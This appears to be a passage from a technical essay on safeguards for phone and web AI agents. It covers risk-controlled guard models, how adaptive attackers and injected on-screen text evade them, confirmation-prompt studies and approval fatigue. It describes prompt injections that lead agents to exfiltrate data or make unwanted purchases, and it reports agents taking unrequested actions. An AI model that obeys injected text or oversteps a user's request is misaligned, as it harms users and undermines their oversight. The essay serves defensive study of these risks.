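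CORA's first model, the Guardian, scores the risk of each proposed action. Actions that score at or below a threshold go ahead. The rest go to a second model, the Diagnostician, which decides whether to abort, have the agent reconsider or ask the user. In one example, CORA asked the user before a one-tap purchase in an app store.

The threshold comes from a method introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It starts with $n$ past cases and gives each one a loss between 0 and $B$. In CORA, the loss is 1 if an action was harmful and the threshold would have let it through, and 0 otherwise. Let $R$ be the average loss over the past cases. The method chooses the most permissive threshold that satisfies

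$$\frac{n}{n+1}R + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$. For $n = 999$, $B = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the condition becomes

$$0.999R + 0.001 \le 0.05, \qquad R \le \frac{0.049}{0.999} \approx 0.049$$

The threshold may therefore let through at most 49 harmful actions in the 999 past cases. With fewer than 19 cases, the term $B/(n+1)$ alone exceeds 5%, so no threshold satisfies the condition.

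That term assumes the next case has the largest possible loss, $B$, so the average loss over all $n+1$ cases stays within $\alpha$ whatever the next case turns out to be. If the next case is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, its loss should be no higher on average than theirs.

The threshold depends on the first $n$ cases but not on the next one, so the proof compares it with the threshold that the method would choose from all $n+1$ losses. The actual threshold is at least as strict, and a stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the limit still holds.

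### What CORA's limit covers

CORA's own condition is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

where $L_i(\tau)$ is the loss on case $i$ at threshold $\tau$. This is the standard rule with $B = 1$, since the losses add up to $nR$.

Feng and colleagues' condition limits harmful actions that go ahead as a share of all *proposed* actions. It therefore doesn't support their statement that, with a 1% limit, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, the guard allows 100, and 40 of those are harmful. The loss is 4%, which is within a 5% limit, even though 40% of the actions that went ahead were harmful.

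The usual proof doesn't cover that second percentage, the harmful share of executed actions. As *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains, the proof requires a loss that changes in only one direction as the threshold moves. But the harmful share can fall when a looser threshold lets in more harmless actions.

The algorithm in the CORA paper also uses a weighted version of the condition, meant to adjust for differences between the past cases and the apps people use. Feng and colleagues claim the exact guarantee for this version only if further assumptions hold.

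In a test with 1,075 cases and a 5% limit, harmful actions went ahead in 2.42% of cases. In another test at the same threshold, they went ahead in 5.67%, which is over the limit. More actions went ahead overall in the second test (93.3%, compared with 89.95%), so the Diagnostician may have released some that the Guardian had stopped, and the threshold can't guarantee anything about the Diagnostician's decisions.

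On 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps, harmful actions went ahead in 4.37% of steps with CORA and 3.58% with the AutoGLM agent alone. However, harmful actions made up a smaller share of executed actions with CORA (5.34%) than with AutoGLM alone (6.42%). CORA's "goal achievement rate" of 79.8% is the share of steps that went ahead, not the share of tasks completed.

False alarms are also common. The CORA and SeerGuard papers both report results for MobileRisk, a benchmark with 102 unsafe runs and 102 safe ones. Their percentages imply that CORA flagged 78 of the unsafe runs and 55 of the safe ones, and that SeerGuard flagged 81 unsafe runs and 41 safe ones.

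### When an attacker chooses the next case

Conformal risk control limits a guard's average error across cases, so a guard can stay within the limit while doing badly in one particular app. The limit also holds only for cases like the past ones, so it may fail after an app update or when an attacker deliberately creates different cases.

If the past cases include many fake virus warnings but an attacker finds that the guard misses hostile text written as a delivery notice, the attacker will send delivery notices. The next case is then no longer exchangeable with the past ones, because the attacker chose it to evade the guard. The guard might miss nearly all such attacks even though it met its 5% limit on the past cases. Giving more weight to particular apps doesn't fix this, since the new attack can appear in an app that the past cases already cover.

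Attackers have got past other defences that rely on a model's judgement. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks got past a combination of two trained defences every time, and past 12 others about as easily.

CORA's Goal-Lock gives some protection against hostile text on the screen. It fixes the user's original goal and tells both models to treat on-screen text as evidence, not as instructions. At a threshold of 0.7, it reduced harmful executions from 5.58% to 1.30%. But the hostile text still reaches both models, so Goal-Lock works only if they follow that instruction. The Guardian is also built on AutoGLM's phone model, which drives one of the tested agents, so the Guardian and that agent may make some of the same mistakes.

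Misses accumulate even if the attacker learns nothing. If each of $k$ independent harmful attempts passes the guard with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{at least one passes}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad 1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

A guard that misses only 1% of harmful attempts therefore lets at least one of 40 through about a third of the time. MobileGrail allowed 20.3% of the committing actions in its test, and at that rate the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 49%. Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating an identical attempt may achieve nothing if the guard always returns the same result. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula suggests. A fixed $60 limit doesn't weaken with repeated attempts, because it blocks a $600 order every time.

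False alarms accumulate too. If a guard wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps, it will interrupt about 26% of tasks that take 30 steps.

### What a confirmation has to show

Users know things that a guard model doesn't, such as whether they would pay $11 for a loaf of bread. But if the confirmation prompt only asks "Place this order?", they won't find out that the order includes an $11 loaf.

The problem can also lie in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A note from a vendor misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, so a prompt that shows only the send action gives the user no reason to refuse.

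Hossain and colleagues designed a confirmation prompt that shows the user's original restriction, the exact action, its combined consequence and the recorded events that support that description. A monitor supplies the facts, so the prompt doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. If the action's details change after approval, the system checks again.

For the grocery order, such a prompt might show that an $11 loaf is replacing a $4 one and give the full street address instead of the label "Home". It could also show that the agent changed this address four minutes ago, after reading a product review.

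They tested four versions on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per version. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
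| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it is uncertain whether organizing that information helped further. After adjustment, people approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the organized version than with the unorganized one, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each version.

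Easier review can make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a better display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong result.

Hossain and colleagues' monitor did well as an automatic gate, without human review. It reduced harmful effects from 52 to 6 in 120 attack runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Attacks adapted to the monitor in advance raised the first agent's total from 6 to 12.

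### Who decides when to ask

Even a good prompt does nothing if it never appears. Let $q$ be the chance that the system asks before a harmful action, and $u$ the chance that the user approves it when asked. If the action goes ahead whenever the system doesn't ask, then

$$P(\text{harmful action goes ahead}) = 1 - q(1-u)$$

With the best prompt in the study, $u$ was 0.242. At that value, 24.2% of harmful actions go ahead if the system always asks the user, and 39.4% go ahead if it asks 80% of the time.

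When the acting model decides whether to ask the user, hostile text on the page can lower $q$, as in the earlier example of a payment disguised as a routine step. The same text may mislead a separate guard such as CORA's Diagnostician.

A fixed rule such as "ask before every order" makes $q$ equal to 1 for every order that is detected, regardless of what the model infers from the page. CELLMATE, the browser extension described earlier, can detect an order from the request to the shop's server, but a monitor that receives only taps can't.

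The question also has to come early enough to prevent a mistake. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), agents at the time typically ran a task to the end and left the user to inspect the result. With a grocery order, the user would find out about an $11 loaf of bread only after paying for it.

### Approval fatigue

A rule that prompts the user about everything raises $q$, and it can also raise $u$ because people stop reading the prompts. In pre-screening for the 16-person study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 people said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. An assistant that learns from such approvals could treat clicks made out of fatigue as the user's preferences.

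*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, sometimes because users wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

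*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes deliberate friction, monitoring for careless approvals, and job roles that don't reward people for approving by default. These measures might make people review more carefully, but most don't reduce the number of approval requests.

### Asking less often

Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of approval requests with Prudentia, an agent that tracks which data came from untrusted sources. If no untrusted text could have influenced a decision, the action can go ahead without approval. Otherwise, a fixed policy check determines whether the user has to approve it. The agent can also use the policy to look for a way to do the task that doesn't require approval.

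Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text once instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can vouch for the email and let the agent complete all ten. But if the user overlooks a hostile instruction in the email, they vouch for that too.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested other ways of asking users for approval less often. 113 people outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked about every action. A second group answered only the questions that a reviewing model forwarded to them. The third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

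| Change | Number of approval requests | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Prudentia instead of approving every consequential action, on AgentDojo | Down to about a third | No successful attacks, assuming users refuse the harmful requests |
| Prudentia on WASP, a web-agent benchmark | From an average of 1.0–3.7 to none | Attack success fell from 14.6–61.1% to 0% |
| Yan's reviewing model | From 18 to 10 | Unrequested actions blocked: 53.9%, compared with 59.6% |
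| Yan's standing rules | From 18 to 10.9 | Unrequested actions blocked: 39.6%, compared with 59.6% |

The WASP result is the strongest in the table, but it covers only commenting and upvoting, which an agent can do without reading what strangers wrote. Prudentia's policy also has a limited scope, since it addresses only the influence of untrusted data. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that it can't replace user confirmation as protection against the model's own mistakes. If the agent chose the $11 loaf through poor judgement alone, Prudentia wouldn't necessarily prompt the user to confirm the choice.

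The reviewing model in Yan's study nearly halved the number of questions put to the user, with a fairly small loss of protection. However, it referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so the study doesn't show what happens when a reviewer misses one.

The standing rules did worse, mostly because people approved unrequested actions when asked. People in this group set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about every action. The study doesn't establish why they approved more. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user might welcome an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment.

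Isolation can also replace some confirmation prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatic approval inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. This works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Sandboxing also suits file edits better than purchases, which take effect outside the sandbox.

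For the weekly grocery order, a fixed rule could compare each new order with the last one the user approved. If the items, prices and street address match, the order goes ahead. Otherwise, the user has to confirm it, and the prompt shows only the differences. The user would see first that an $11 loaf had replaced a $4 one.
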